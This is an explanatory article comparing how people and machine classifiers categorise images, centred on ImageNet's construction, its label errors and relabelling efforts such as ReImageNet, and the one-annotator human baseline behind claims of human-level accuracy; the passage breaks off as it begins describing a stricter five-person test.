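# How humans and machines classify images differently, with ImageNet as the main case

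## What it means to classify an image, for a person and for a machine

Image classification means deciding what kind of thing a picture shows and naming it. People do it whenever they look at a photograph and call it a dog or a bridge. Computer programs called image classifiers take in the picture as a grid of numbers and calculate a category name from it. Researchers have compared the two for more than a decade, mostly on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs, each labeled with a category. They have mainly used ImageNet-1k, the part of ImageNet that has 1,000 categories and serves as the standard test. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), accuracy on ImageNet-1k is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition.

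People and classifiers are given different tasks. Someone shown a small white terrier and asked what it is will almost always say "dog". A classifier built for ImageNet-1k cannot give that answer, because "dog" is not among its 1,000 categories, so it has to pick a breed, such as Sealyham terrier.

### The names people choose

Any object belongs to many categories at once. The terrier is a Sealyham terrier, a dog and an animal. *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976) argued that one level of generality is special for people, and called it the basic level. It is the most general level at which the members of a category still share many features, have similar shapes and are used with similar movements. "Chair" is a basic-level category, "furniture" is a superordinate category above it, and "kitchen chair" is a subordinate category below it.

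To find the level, the researchers asked 200 students to list the features of named things, and counted a feature only if at least six of the 20 students who saw that name listed it. Furniture had three such features. Tables, lamps and chairs averaged nine, and more specific kinds, such as kitchen chairs and desk lamps, averaged 10.3. So knowing that a piece of furniture is a chair roughly triples the number of features a person can expect it to have, while knowing which kind of chair it is adds very few.

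Rosch and colleagues put the same idea in terms of probability. The cue validity of a feature for a category is the probability that a thing with that feature belongs to the category. The sum of the cue validities of all a category's features, which is not itself a probability and can exceed 1, measures how well the category stands apart from others. The sum is highest for categories at a middle level, such as chair. It is low for furniture because pieces of furniture have few features in common. It is also low for kitchen chair because nearly everything true of a kitchen chair is also true of a living-room chair, so those features barely help tell the two apart.

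People usually name objects at the basic level. When students wrote names under colour pictures of 54 objects, 1,595 of the 1,618 names they gave were basic-level names. Some students still wrote "chair" when only a more specific name would have distinguished the picture from its neighbour in their packet. The students also knew the superordinate names, since nobody made a mistake when asked whether right and wrong ones fit the same pictures. Students confirmed basic-level names fastest. When they heard a name and then saw a picture, they took 535 milliseconds to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a superordinate one and 659 for a subordinate one.

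The basic level also depends on how much a person knows about the objects. Following anthropologists' work on plant names, Rosch and colleagues had expected "oak", "trout" and "sparrow" to be basic, but their students treated "tree", "fish" and "bird" as basic instead. The researchers wondered whether a fish expert would have done the same. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) tested experts and found that, within their own field, they used subordinate names as often as basic-level ones and categorised just as fast with them. The 1976 naming test did not include dogs, but a sorting experiment in the same paper treated "dog" as basic, along with "cat", "butterfly" and "fish". Three-year-olds shown two animals of one such kind and a vehicle (or the reverse) picked out the matching pair 99% of the time, but only 55% of the time when the pair had just "animal" or "vehicle" in common. Most people, then, recognise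 a terrier as a dog before they recognise its breed, while a breeder or keen owner recognises the breed just as quickly.

Human categories also have an internal structure. On the older view, which goes back to Aristotle, a category has a definition that a thing either meets or does not. In the 1970s, psychologists replaced this with a view based on degrees, in which some members are better examples than others and the best ones, the prototypes, serve as the centre of the category. Rosch and Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance. The more features a thing shares with other members of its category, and the fewer it shares with members of other categories, the more typical it is. A robin is small, flies, sings and nests in trees, as many birds do, and a penguin does none of this. Familiarity does not fully explain typicality. As the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* points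 out, a person may see rugs and tables equally often and still find the table a much more typical piece of furniture. A rival account, exemplar theory, holds that people compare a new thing with remembered instances rather than a prototype, but there too resemblance comes in degrees. Typicality is different from membership, since a penguin is an atypical bird but clearly a bird. At the edge of a category, though, membership itself becomes doubtful, and people may disagree about whether a rug is furniture at all.

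A person can also answer without using any name on the list. In one part of the naming experiment, Rosch and colleagues let people tick a "Don't know" box. In another study in the same paper, they found that American Sign Language signers had no fixed sign for some categories of object. When signers needed to refer to such an object, they explained it at length or spelled out the English word. Someone who sees an unfamiliar object in a photograph can likewise call it "some kind of kitchen gadget with a crank".

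### From pixels to one class

The standard machine for classifying images is a supervised classifier, a neural network that learns from images paired with class labels. A class is one of the fixed categories the network can assign, and a label is the class somebody has recorded for an image.

The network typically starts from an image shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue, which makes 150,528 numbers. It multiplies, adds and transforms these numbers through many layers, using millions of adjustable values called weights, and produces one score per class, or 1,000 scores for ImageNet-1k. A score can be any number, positive or negative, and a higher score means more support for that class relative to the others.

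A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the output for class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)).

Take a toy network with three classes, and suppose that it computes the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0 for some photograph:

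| Class | Score | exp(score) | Softmax output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealyham terrier | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| Whippet | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Fire engine | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |
| Sum | | 11.107 | 1.000 |

The classifier's answer is the class with the highest output, here Sealyham terrier at 0.665. People often read that number as the network's confidence in its answer.

If the same network receives a photograph of a teapot, which fits none of its three classes, the scores might all be ten points lower than they were for the terrier, at −8, −9 and −10. The softmax outputs would still be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, because they depend only on the differences between scores. They would still sum to 1, and one class must still rank first. A network could give the teapot nearly equal scores, which would produce outputs near 0.33, but the formula doesn't guarantee this, and it takes experiments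 to find out how real networks respond to images that fit none of their classes. Such images also occur in ImageNet-1k. Volkov and colleagues found that 3.8% of the images in its validation set, the part on which researchers usually report accuracy, contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

Softmax outputs differ from graded membership in human judgement. A person can judge a penguin to be a poor example of a bird without judging it a better example of anything else. Softmax outputs always sum to 1, so one class's output can rise only if another's falls. In a photograph of a terrier next to a whippet, both names apply fully, but their outputs cannot both be above 0.5.

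The weights are set by training. The network processes a labelled image, and a formula called the loss measures how far off the outputs are. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the output for the labelled class. For the photograph in the table, it is −ln 0.665, or about 0.41, if the label is Sealyham terrier, and −ln 0.090, or about 2.41, if the label is fire engine. The training program then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over all the training images many times. Because the loss depends only on the output for the labelled class, it does not distinguish between kinds of mistake. When the label is Sealyham terrier, a network that puts the remaining 0.335 on whippet has the same loss as one that puts it on fire engine, though a child would find the second mistake much stranger. Networks may still come to treat breeds of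 dog as similar, since similar pictures tend to produce similar scores, but doing so does not in itself lower the loss.

### Building ImageNet

Training of this kind needs a great many labelled pictures, and ImageNet supplied them. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. Husky comes under working dog, working dog under dog, and dog, a few steps further up, under mammal. WordNet has about 80,000 noun sets, and the team aimed to illustrate most of them with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

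ImageNet's creators searched for each noun's synonyms on several image search engines. Because the engines limited the number of results, they also added the names of broader categories to the queries ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidate pictures per noun on average. Only about a tenth of image search results were accurate at the time, so people had to remove most of the candidates.

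People on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, did that work. Each worker saw a set of candidate pictures with the definition of one noun and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained such an object. Workers were to mark a picture regardless of clutter, the number of objects, or whether the object was partly hidden. Several workers judged each picture, and the number of votes depended on the noun. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% probable that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% probable that it showed a Burmese cat, so the finer category needed more votes.

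The workers only confirmed or rejected a name that the search query had already attached to a picture. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, stress that the workers also did not know what the other classes were. ImageNet-1k has 24 breeds of terrier. A worker who sees a Staffordshire bull terrier under the heading "American Staffordshire terrier" has little reason to object without knowing that both are on the list. Deng and colleagues had an independent group check a sample of 80 nouns, and 99.7% of the pictures passed. But this group, too, judged whether a picture fitted the name already given to it, and later annotators who chose among classes found far more labels wrong.

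ImageNet would have been a different collection if the team had asked people what they saw in pictures. Deng and colleagues compare it with the labels from ESP, an online game in which two players separately type words for the same picture and try to match each other. Players produced millions of labels, mostly at Rosch's basic level, such as "bird", and seldom wrote more specific ones such as "sparrow". ImageNet's designers wanted pictures at every depth of the hierarchy, so they started from WordNet's nouns to avoid the preference for basic-level words that Rosch had measured.

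ImageNet-1k comes from the annual competition that began in 2010 using the ImageNet collection. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers picked the 1,000 classes. In the first year they drew nouns at random from ImageNet and removed the obscure ones. They also required that no class be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, so "dog" cannot be a class if "whippet" is one. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, which brought the number of breeds to 120. The list has stayed the same since. Some classes, such as "balloon", "fountain" and "T-shirt", have names that anybody might use, while naming the 120 breeds takes a specialist vocabulary.

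The 2012 edition has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Each image has one label.

### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

With one label per image, scoring is simple. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier's first choice equals the recorded label. Top-5 accuracy is the share on which the recorded label is among the five classes with the highest outputs. If the label is "whippet" and the network ranks Italian greyhound first, another hound second and whippet third, the image counts as wrong under top-1 and right under top-5. Random guessing would score 0.1% on top-1 and 0.5% on top-5.

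The competition let programs submit five guesses per image because a photograph may show several objects. A photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a lamp, and a program can't determine from the image which of them the search query was for. Tsipras and colleagues accept that top-5 scoring takes care of most such cases, but they object that it inflates accuracy on pictures with a single object, where four of the five guesses are wrong but carry no penalty. Top-5 and top-1 accuracy can differ widely for the same network, so anyone comparing networks with people has to specify which one they are using.

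### Models that classify through language

Two newer kinds of system do not have the 1,000 classes built into them. A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, such as captions, instead of class labels. One of its two networks turns an image into a long list of numbers (a vector), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training moves the vectors of an image and its own text closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a picture, a researcher writes out the class names, and the program picks the name whose vector is closest to the picture's. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested models of this kind, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, following the usual practice of putting each name into several stock phrases and averaging the results. Some name is always the closest,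 so the model still can't answer outside the list. But because the list is text, anyone who wants "dog" as an option can type it in, whereas a supervised classifier would need a new output and more training.

A multimodal language model is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that takes images as well as text. One part of it converts the picture into vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the question. The model also uses softmax, but to choose each successive fragment of its reply, so the reply can be any string of words, such as a breed, a list of three objects, a description, or a statement that the picture is too blurred to tell. In this respect it is closer to a person than to a supervised classifier. Such models also seem to have learned people's naming habits. *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models* (Sawyer, Roberts and Moore,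 2025) found that two open models, Llama 3.2 Vision Instruct and Molmo 7B-D, prefer basic-level names, and that their preferences shift as those of human experts do. The paper suggests that the models acquired these preferences from the human data they were trained on. (Its title uses "vision-language model" broadly, as many papers do, to include systems that write free text.)

That freedom makes such a model hard to score on ImageNet-1k, where "dog" is not a valid answer. Kisel and colleagues compare three ways of getting a class from it. In the open format, the model names the picture in its own words, after a few examples in the prompt that show how specific the name should be, and a program then finds the class name closest in meaning. In the multiple-choice format, the model picks from four names, one of them correct. This inflates the model's accuracy by an amount that depends on the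 wrong options. Replacing random ones with classes that are easy to confuse with the right one lowered accuracy by 10 to 15%. In the closed format, the prompt lists all 1,000 names, but models sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list. Earlier studies counted such replies as errors, while Kisel and colleagues match them to the nearest class.

The choice of format changes the results considerably. On 31,250 ImageNet images with their original labels, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 70.9% in the open format and 75.4% in the closed one, or 76.4% after its off-list replies were matched to classes. LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, did better in the open format, scoring 62.0% compared with 43.4% in the closed one. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the scores are dated. But no single format gave every model its best result, and an accuracy figure for a multimodal model means little unless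 the reader knows what question the model was asked.

Some test prompts also forbid the model to express doubt. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout with a prompt that tells the model to choose exactly one of the 1,000 classes and adds, "If uncertain, guess the most likely class. Never apologise or mention uncertainty." A model given that prompt has to answer the way a supervised classifier does, with one name from the list whatever the picture shows.

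## When an image has one correct label, several or none

Researchers score a classifier against labels they call the ground truth. For ImageNet-1k, these are nearly always the labels from 2012, which allow only one per image. A single label is a bad fit for many photographs.

One validation image has the label "computer mouse". It shows a mouse, but also a desk, a keyboard, the keyboard's space bar, a mobile phone, a window shade, a T-shirt and a hoodie, all of which are ImageNet-1k classes. A classifier that answers "desk" is marked wrong because the answer doesn't match the ground-truth label, even though there is a desk in the picture.

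When an image contains several objects, its label depends on the search query that found it. Suppose a search for "picket fence" returns a photograph of a wedding party in front of one. A worker asked whether the photograph contains a picket fence will rightly say yes, and "picket fence" becomes the only answer counted as correct, even though most people would call the picture a wedding. Tsipras and colleagues found real examples. In a photograph labelled "ladle", most annotators took a fountain to be the main object, and in one labelled "bulletproof vest", most chose an assault rifle.

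A single object can also belong to two classes. An elephant belongs to one of the elephant classes and to "tusker", a class for animals with tusks. The organisers' rule that no class may be an ancestor of another in WordNet did not prevent such overlaps. Other pairs of classes mean practically the same thing, such as "laptop" and "notebook", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Seashore and lakeside are separate classes, but a photograph of sand and water may not show which it is.

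Other images have one correct label, but most people can't work it out from the picture alone. A snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that evolved to look almost the same. Volkov and colleagues confirmed this with a reverse image search, which led to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

Some images have no correct label on the list. The class "black-footed ferret" refers to an endangered wild species, but Kisel and colleagues report that almost all its images show domestic ferrets. The relabelling team renamed the class "domestic ferret", which gave those images a correct label. Ground truth therefore depends on how people define the classes as well as on what they see in the images.

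### How ReImageNet was made

In 2026, Volkov and colleagues released ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. The researchers trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, to do the labelling. The group included geology specialists, dog enthusiasts and car buffs, but no experts on most of the wildlife. The annotators practised on deliberately difficult classes, and the researchers checked the results before letting them start. Later, the researchers sometimes gave several annotators the same images without telling them, to see whether their labels agreed.

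The original workers had judged one proposed name at a time. The new annotators reviewed the classes in 97 related groups, so that they would see similar classes together. They looked through the images in a class before writing its definition, because the official name was often misleading. WordNet defines "ear, spike, capitulum" as a spike of grain, but most of the images show corn. The class "tiger cat" contained striped tabbies, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. When a name did not match the images, the team preferred to change the name rather than remove images.

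The annotators then drew a box around each object and assigned it a class. An object detector suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP, a vision-language model, suggested the 20 class names it ranked highest, with example images for each. Annotators could ignore these suggestions, mark an object as "not sure" or record that an image contained none of the 1,000 classes.

At first, the annotators had to label every listed object they could find. In a photograph of a balloon, this included a minivan and its wheels, which were so small that annotators had to zoom in and use context to recognise them. Because the number of labels depended on how hard an annotator looked, the team limited the task to objects that stand out on first viewing. Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but concluded that nobody can annotate a collection of this size in one pass. Their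 annotators are still checking the earlier work against the final definitions, though the researchers expect only minor changes.

The current labels divide the validation set as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One listed class, the same as the original label | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One listed class, different from the original label | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several listed classes, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
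| Several listed classes, but not the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No listed class | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the original labels are incorrect, the sum of the second, fourth and fifth rows. Several labels apply to 33.3% of the images. Top-1 accuracy treats every image as if it belonged in the first row, but little more than half do.

### Why earlier counts were lower

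Volkov and colleagues report that 33.3% of images have several labels, and compare this with the 11.0% to 21.6% found by four earlier relabelling projects. Most of the difference comes from how the projects looked for extra labels.

The 11.0% comes from Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They used a network to find labels that might be wrong. Their program compared the network's probability for the recorded class with its highest probability for any other class, and flagged the 5,440 validation images on which the recorded class did worst in this comparison. Five workers then judged each flagged image, choosing the recorded label, the network's top alternative, both or neither. The researchers counted an error when fewer than three workers chose the recorded label. They found 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the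 validation set. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the other 44,560 images.

A majority of workers chose "both" for 597 images. That is 11.0% of the flagged images but only 1.2% of the validation set, so the figure can't be compared directly with the other projects' shares. The workers also had no way to report a third object.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) found several labels on 14.9% of images. The researchers used six networks to propose candidate classes. When all six agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without showing the image to anyone. A photograph labeled "desk" that also shows a lamp would keep its one label if every network answered "desk". Five raters judged each of the remaining 24,889 images, considering up to eight candidates at a time, and were asked to accept a label only if they were 95% sure. Roughly 29% of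 these images had several labels, which is much closer to the share in ReImageNet.

Tsipras and colleagues found that 21.6% of a sample of 10,000 images had more than one label. Their annotators had to choose one label per distinct object, so a mushroom that belongs to both "agaric" and "mushroom" counted once, while in ReImageNet it has two labels. This explains only a small part of the difference between the two datasets, since only 912 of the 16,666 multi-label images in ReImageNet lack a second box with its own label. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their original instruction to label everything, and some of the small objects labeled under that instruction may still be in the data. There is probably no single true share of multi-label images, because it depends on how noticeable an object has to be to count.

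Relabelling projects also disagree about which labels are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReImageNet with the labels from Beyer and colleagues, and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to Beyer and colleagues. (The 11.1% is slightly below Volkov and colleagues' figure because Guo left out images with unsure annotations.) The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of images. These figures imply that both reject only about 6% of the original labels. The case for thousands of errors is therefore strong, but whether a particular label outside that 6% counts as wrong often depends on which relabelling is used.

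### What the new labels do to scores

Scoring with several correct labels requires a different measure. Beyer and colleagues proposed counting an answer as correct if it is any one of the labels accepted for the image, and this is called multi-label accuracy. If pᵢ is the classifier's first choice for image i, Lᵢ is the set of accepted classes and n is the number of images with at least one accepted class, then

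accuracy = (number of images for which pᵢ is in Lᵢ) / n.

Volkov and colleagues add near-duplicates to Lᵢ, so that "notebook" is correct wherever "laptop" is, and leave out images with no listed class. (Kisel and colleagues, in their earlier study of 625 classes, had counted any answer on those images as correct.)

The measure is more lenient than top-1 accuracy because a classifier has more ways to be right, but images with more labels were not easier to classify. EVA-02, a supervised classifier that leads a public ImageNet-1k ranking, was right on 91.5% of single-label images and 91.1% of multi-label ones. Volkov and colleagues point out that images with many labels tend to be complex scenes with many small objects.

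The new labels helped some kinds of model much more than others. The multimodal language models in the table answered in the open format, without a list of classes. The last column covers the 2,763 images that show one listed class but were originally labeled as a different one.

| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Images with one class, originally mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.54% | 77.64% | 46.11% |
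| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 70.95% | 77.04% | 45.71% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | Vision-language model | 86.74% | 88.99% | 42.60% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised classifier | 87.07% | 88.23% | 36.74% |
| EVA-02 | Supervised classifier | 91.33% | 91.38% | 35.58% |

EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02, the models trained on ImageNet's own labels, gained least from the new labels. EVA-02 gained 0.05 points, while GPT-5.4 gained 5.10. GPT-5.4's lower original score left it more room to improve, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. The new labels removed 19% of GPT-5.4's errors and 17% of SigLIP 2's, although SigLIP 2 started 14 points higher. They removed only 9% of EfficientNetV2's errors, although its original score was almost the same as SigLIP 2's, and less than 1% of EVA-02's.

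EVA-02's score barely changed because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. It could gain credit but not lose it on images whose accepted classes include the original label, so its losses must have come from the 4,150 images for which the annotators replaced that label with one or more other classes. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 had predicted the rejected label on at least a third of these, about 1,370 images.

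Some of these answers may be ordinary mistakes, since a network can confuse a sidewinder with a horned viper just as a person can. But a network can also learn wrong labels from its training set. EVA-02 could have done so without seeing the validation labels, because the same search engines and the same kind of workers produced both sets. If searches for "Saharan horned viper" also brought sidewinders into the training set, a network would learn to call sidewinders horned vipers, and those answers would count as correct on ImageNet.

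### Learning how a dataset is labelled

Researchers suspected this well before ReImageNet. Beyer and colleagues tested it with photographs labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of them ImageNet classes. They calculated that a classifier that knew every correct class in each picture and picked one at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time. If ImageNet's choice among the correct labels were random too, no classifier could do better than that. Two of the best networks of the time scored 71.1%, so they must have learned something about which correct label ImageNet uses for which kind of picture.

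To test whether the networks had learned to name the main object, Tsipras and colleagues asked people which object was the main one. In 650 of the 2,156 multi-object images in their sample, most annotators chose something other than the labelled object. Networks still predicted the recorded label on these images much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, in photographs labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, people tend to choose "military uniform" as the main object, while networks predict "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the networks have picked up on a pattern in the dataset: photographs labelled "pickelhaube" often contain uniforms, but photographs labelled "military uniform" seldom contain a pickelhaube. Predicting "pickelhaube" when both are present therefore tends to match the ImageNet label, though it may not work on photographs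 from elsewhere.

Northcutt and colleagues found a similar effect for labels that are plainly wrong. On images whose labels their workers had corrected, larger networks matched the original, wrong label more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected label less often. These images were too few to change how the networks ranked on the full validation set. But if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just six percentage points, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

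Learning these habits accounts for only part of the progress on ImageNet. Beyer and colleagues sorted their networks by accuracy on the original labels. In the less accurate half, each additional point on the original labels came with 0.86 of a point on the new labels, compared with 0.51 in the more accurate half. The more accurate networks were still getting better at naming what was in the picture, but only about half as fast as their ImageNet scores rose. For some networks, when the network and the original label disagreed and the raters accepted only one of the two, they more often accepted the network's answer.

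### Do labels made with a model's help favour models?

If networks can be right where the labels are wrong, it makes sense to show annotators the networks' answers. Kisel and colleagues tried this on the 2,972 images in their study for which annotators' new labels from a first round did not include the original label. In a second round, annotators saw four sets of labels for each image, in random order and without their sources: the original label, the first-round labels, and one set each from GPT-4o and SigLIP 2.

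GPT-4o disagreed with the first-round labels on about half of these images. The annotators adopted its answer, as a replacement or an addition, for 52.6% of the disputed images with one first-round label and 49.5% of those with several. They judged the first-round label completely wrong for 50.6% of the disputed images with one label. Trained people who had studied the classes had thus made many mistakes on difficult images, and GPT-4o's answers helped to find them. But GPT-4o was not reliable enough to replace the annotators, who rejected its answers about as often as they accepted them.

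In the same experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2,972 images rose from about 34% to 55% after the second pass, on labels that its own answers had helped to shape. Some of that rise reflects real corrections, and some may come from annotators going along with a plausible suggestion. Hiding where a suggestion came from prevents annotators from trusting it because of its source, but the suggestion can still influence which label they choose. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk. In their current round of checks, annotators see the predictions of multimodal language models, the group that gains most from the new labels.

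There is good evidence that this does not explain the pattern in the scores. Volkov and colleagues also scored the models on the four earlier relabelling projects. Those projects date from 2020 and 2021, so they could not have used suggestions from these models. GPT-5.4 gained more than EVA-02 on all four. On the labels from Beyer and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 77.53% and EVA-02 scored 91.39%, almost exactly what they scored on ReImageNet.

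Kisel and colleagues got a similar result when they used an expert's labels to score models on 159 images from four classes in the weasel family. The expert had found 30% of the original labels wrong. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% to 84%, and EVA-02's from 74% to 81%. GPT-4o correctly classified 74% of the 47 images whose original labels were wrong, and EVA-02 57%.

The models' suggestions may still have affected individual labels, and could account for a difference of a few points between similar models on ReImageNet. If no model suggests an object and no annotator notices it, the labels will omit it, and a classifier that names it will be marked wrong. The annotators' background also matters. All seven were European, and Volkov and colleagues mention the abaya, a robe worn by many Muslim women, as a class they had to learn about online.

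### Errors passed on to other tests

Researchers have built many other tests from ImageNet by reusing its images or collecting new ones for its classes. Some are deliberately difficult. To build ImageNet-A, researchers collected web photographs, kept those that a ResNet-50 network got wrong, and had people select clear pictures of single objects from them. For ImageNet-Hard, researchers searched seven ImageNet-style collections and kept the images that CLIP, a vision-language model, got wrong in every one of 324 zoomed-in crops.

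Selecting images in this way has a side effect, because a network also fails on an image when its label is wrong. Guo measured this on the original validation set with 66 supervised classifiers. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the selection, and f the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

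θ = πc / f.

All 66 classifiers failed on 1,892 images, so f was 3.8%. By ReImageNet's labels, π was 11.1% and θ was 61%, so c, the share of wrongly labelled images that survived, was about 21%. Fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled images survived. Only 11% of the survivors were correctly labelled images of a single listed object, which is the kind of image a builder of hard tests is looking for.

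About half of ImageNet-Hard's 10,980 images come from ImageNet, and Guo matched most of these to their originals in the validation set. According to ReImageNet's labels, every answer that ImageNet-Hard accepts is wrong for 32% of the matched images. ImageNet-Hard's creators had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

The evidence on ImageNet-A is less clear. Volkov and colleagues estimated its labelling errors from images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 gave the same answer. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the shared answer was wrong by the new labels in 2.6% of cases. On ImageNet-A, it differed from the recorded label in 14.8%. They attributed the difference to wrong labels, estimated that at least 433 of the 7,500 images (5.8%) were mislabelled, and concluded that tests derived from ImageNet amplify its errors.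 The estimate depends on the two models being as reliable on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet, which is doubtful for pictures chosen because a network got them wrong.

Guo had one person label 200 ImageNet-A images without seeing the models' answers. Of the 140 images this person could decide on, 10% had a wrong label (95% confidence interval 5 to 16%). This is consistent with the minimum of 5.8%, but it is no higher than the rate for ImageNet, so it shows no sign of amplification. The people who picked out clear pictures for ImageNet-A may have removed many of the errors that the selection let through. The result rests on one annotator and a small sample, and depending on the 60 undecided images, the true share could be anywhere from 7 to 37%. Guo also had two newer multimodal models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judge the same labels. Together they caught only one of the errors the annotator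 had found, so models that help with relabelling ImageNet may be of little use on pictures chosen for their difficulty.

Correcting ImageNet-Hard changed its scores less than one might expect from the 32%. When Guo added ReImageNet's classes to the accepted answers for the ImageNet half, the score of the best of 103 classifiers rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When Guo instead accepted only classes present in the picture and left out images with no listed class, it rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. These stricter labels made 26% of the classifier's former errors correct, but they also made 13% of its former correct answers wrong, because it had matched the recorded label by naming something that was not in the picture.

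## What "human-level accuracy" measures

Researchers have tested people as well as networks on ImageNet. People's score on a test is called its human baseline, and a classifier that matches that baseline is said to have human-level accuracy. ImageNet's best-known human baseline is a top-5 error of 5.1%, meaning that a person's five guesses did not include the recorded label for about one image in 20. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives roughly 5% as the error rate of "a trained human".

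The singular is accurate. The 5.1% comes from Russakovsky and colleagues, who tested two people and got the figure from one of them.

### One annotator and 1,500 photographs

The annotator saw a test photograph next to a list of all 1,000 classes, each with 13 example images. The list grouped similar classes together, and he could search it by name. He then picked five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which classes existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised. The first, called A1 in the paper, practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, averaging about a minute each. He was probably Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper, who writes on his website that people jokingly call him "the reference human for ImageNet".

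A1 got about 76 of the 1,500 images wrong, which gives the 5.1% figure. That was better than GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 competition, which had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator, A2, practised on only 100 images, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. If A2 had been the only person tested, a network would already have passed the human baseline in 2013, when the best entry had an error of 11.2%.

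The researchers also looked at why A1 failed. In 28 cases he confused similar kinds of animal, such as breeds of dog or species of monkey. In another 18 he had not realised that the right class was on the list, which was also the reason for almost half of A2's errors. Once someone pointed out the class, it usually clearly applied. Twelve errors came from pictures with many objects, and four from example images that showed too little variety. If all 13 examples of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, are black, an annotator may wrongly rule out a brown one.

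About 60% of A1's errors came from not knowing breeds and species or the list of classes. GoogLeNet had the whole list built in, and only seven of its errors involved similar kinds of animal or object. The researchers attributed 22 of its errors to very small or thin objects, 13 to photo filters and six to drawings, toys, statues and the like, but none of A1's errors to any of these. A1's 5.1% error rate mostly measures how well one man had learned ImageNet's classes from 500 practice images.

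### The announcements of 2015

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the full test set and claimed to be the first published result in which a machine surpassed people on ImageNet. *Batch Normalization* (2015) soon followed with 4.82%. *Introduction to Computer Vision* instead credits ResNet, a later network that reached 3.57% the same year, with surpassing people first.

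Each of the first two results came from combining the outputs of six networks. The best single network in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had an error of 5.71%, which would not have beaten A1. Because A1 labelled only 1,500 images, the 95% confidence interval around his error runs from about 4% to 6%, so the winning margin of 0.16 points is too small to show that the networks were better than he was, let alone better than people in general.

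The paper made a narrower claim than the one that spread from it. It said that the result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday things. Its networks had a top-5 error of 49% on photographs labelled "letter opener".

Top-5 scoring made the comparison even less informative. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, point out that ImageNet-1k has five classes of turtle. A person or network that recognises a turtle but can't tell which kind it is can name all five and be marked correct.

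### Five people and a 400-page guide

Shankar and colleagues designed a stricter test. It allowed one answer per image and used multi-label accuracy, so naming any listed object in the picture counted as correct. The five people who took it were all co-authors, since it was hard to persuade anyone else to put in the time.

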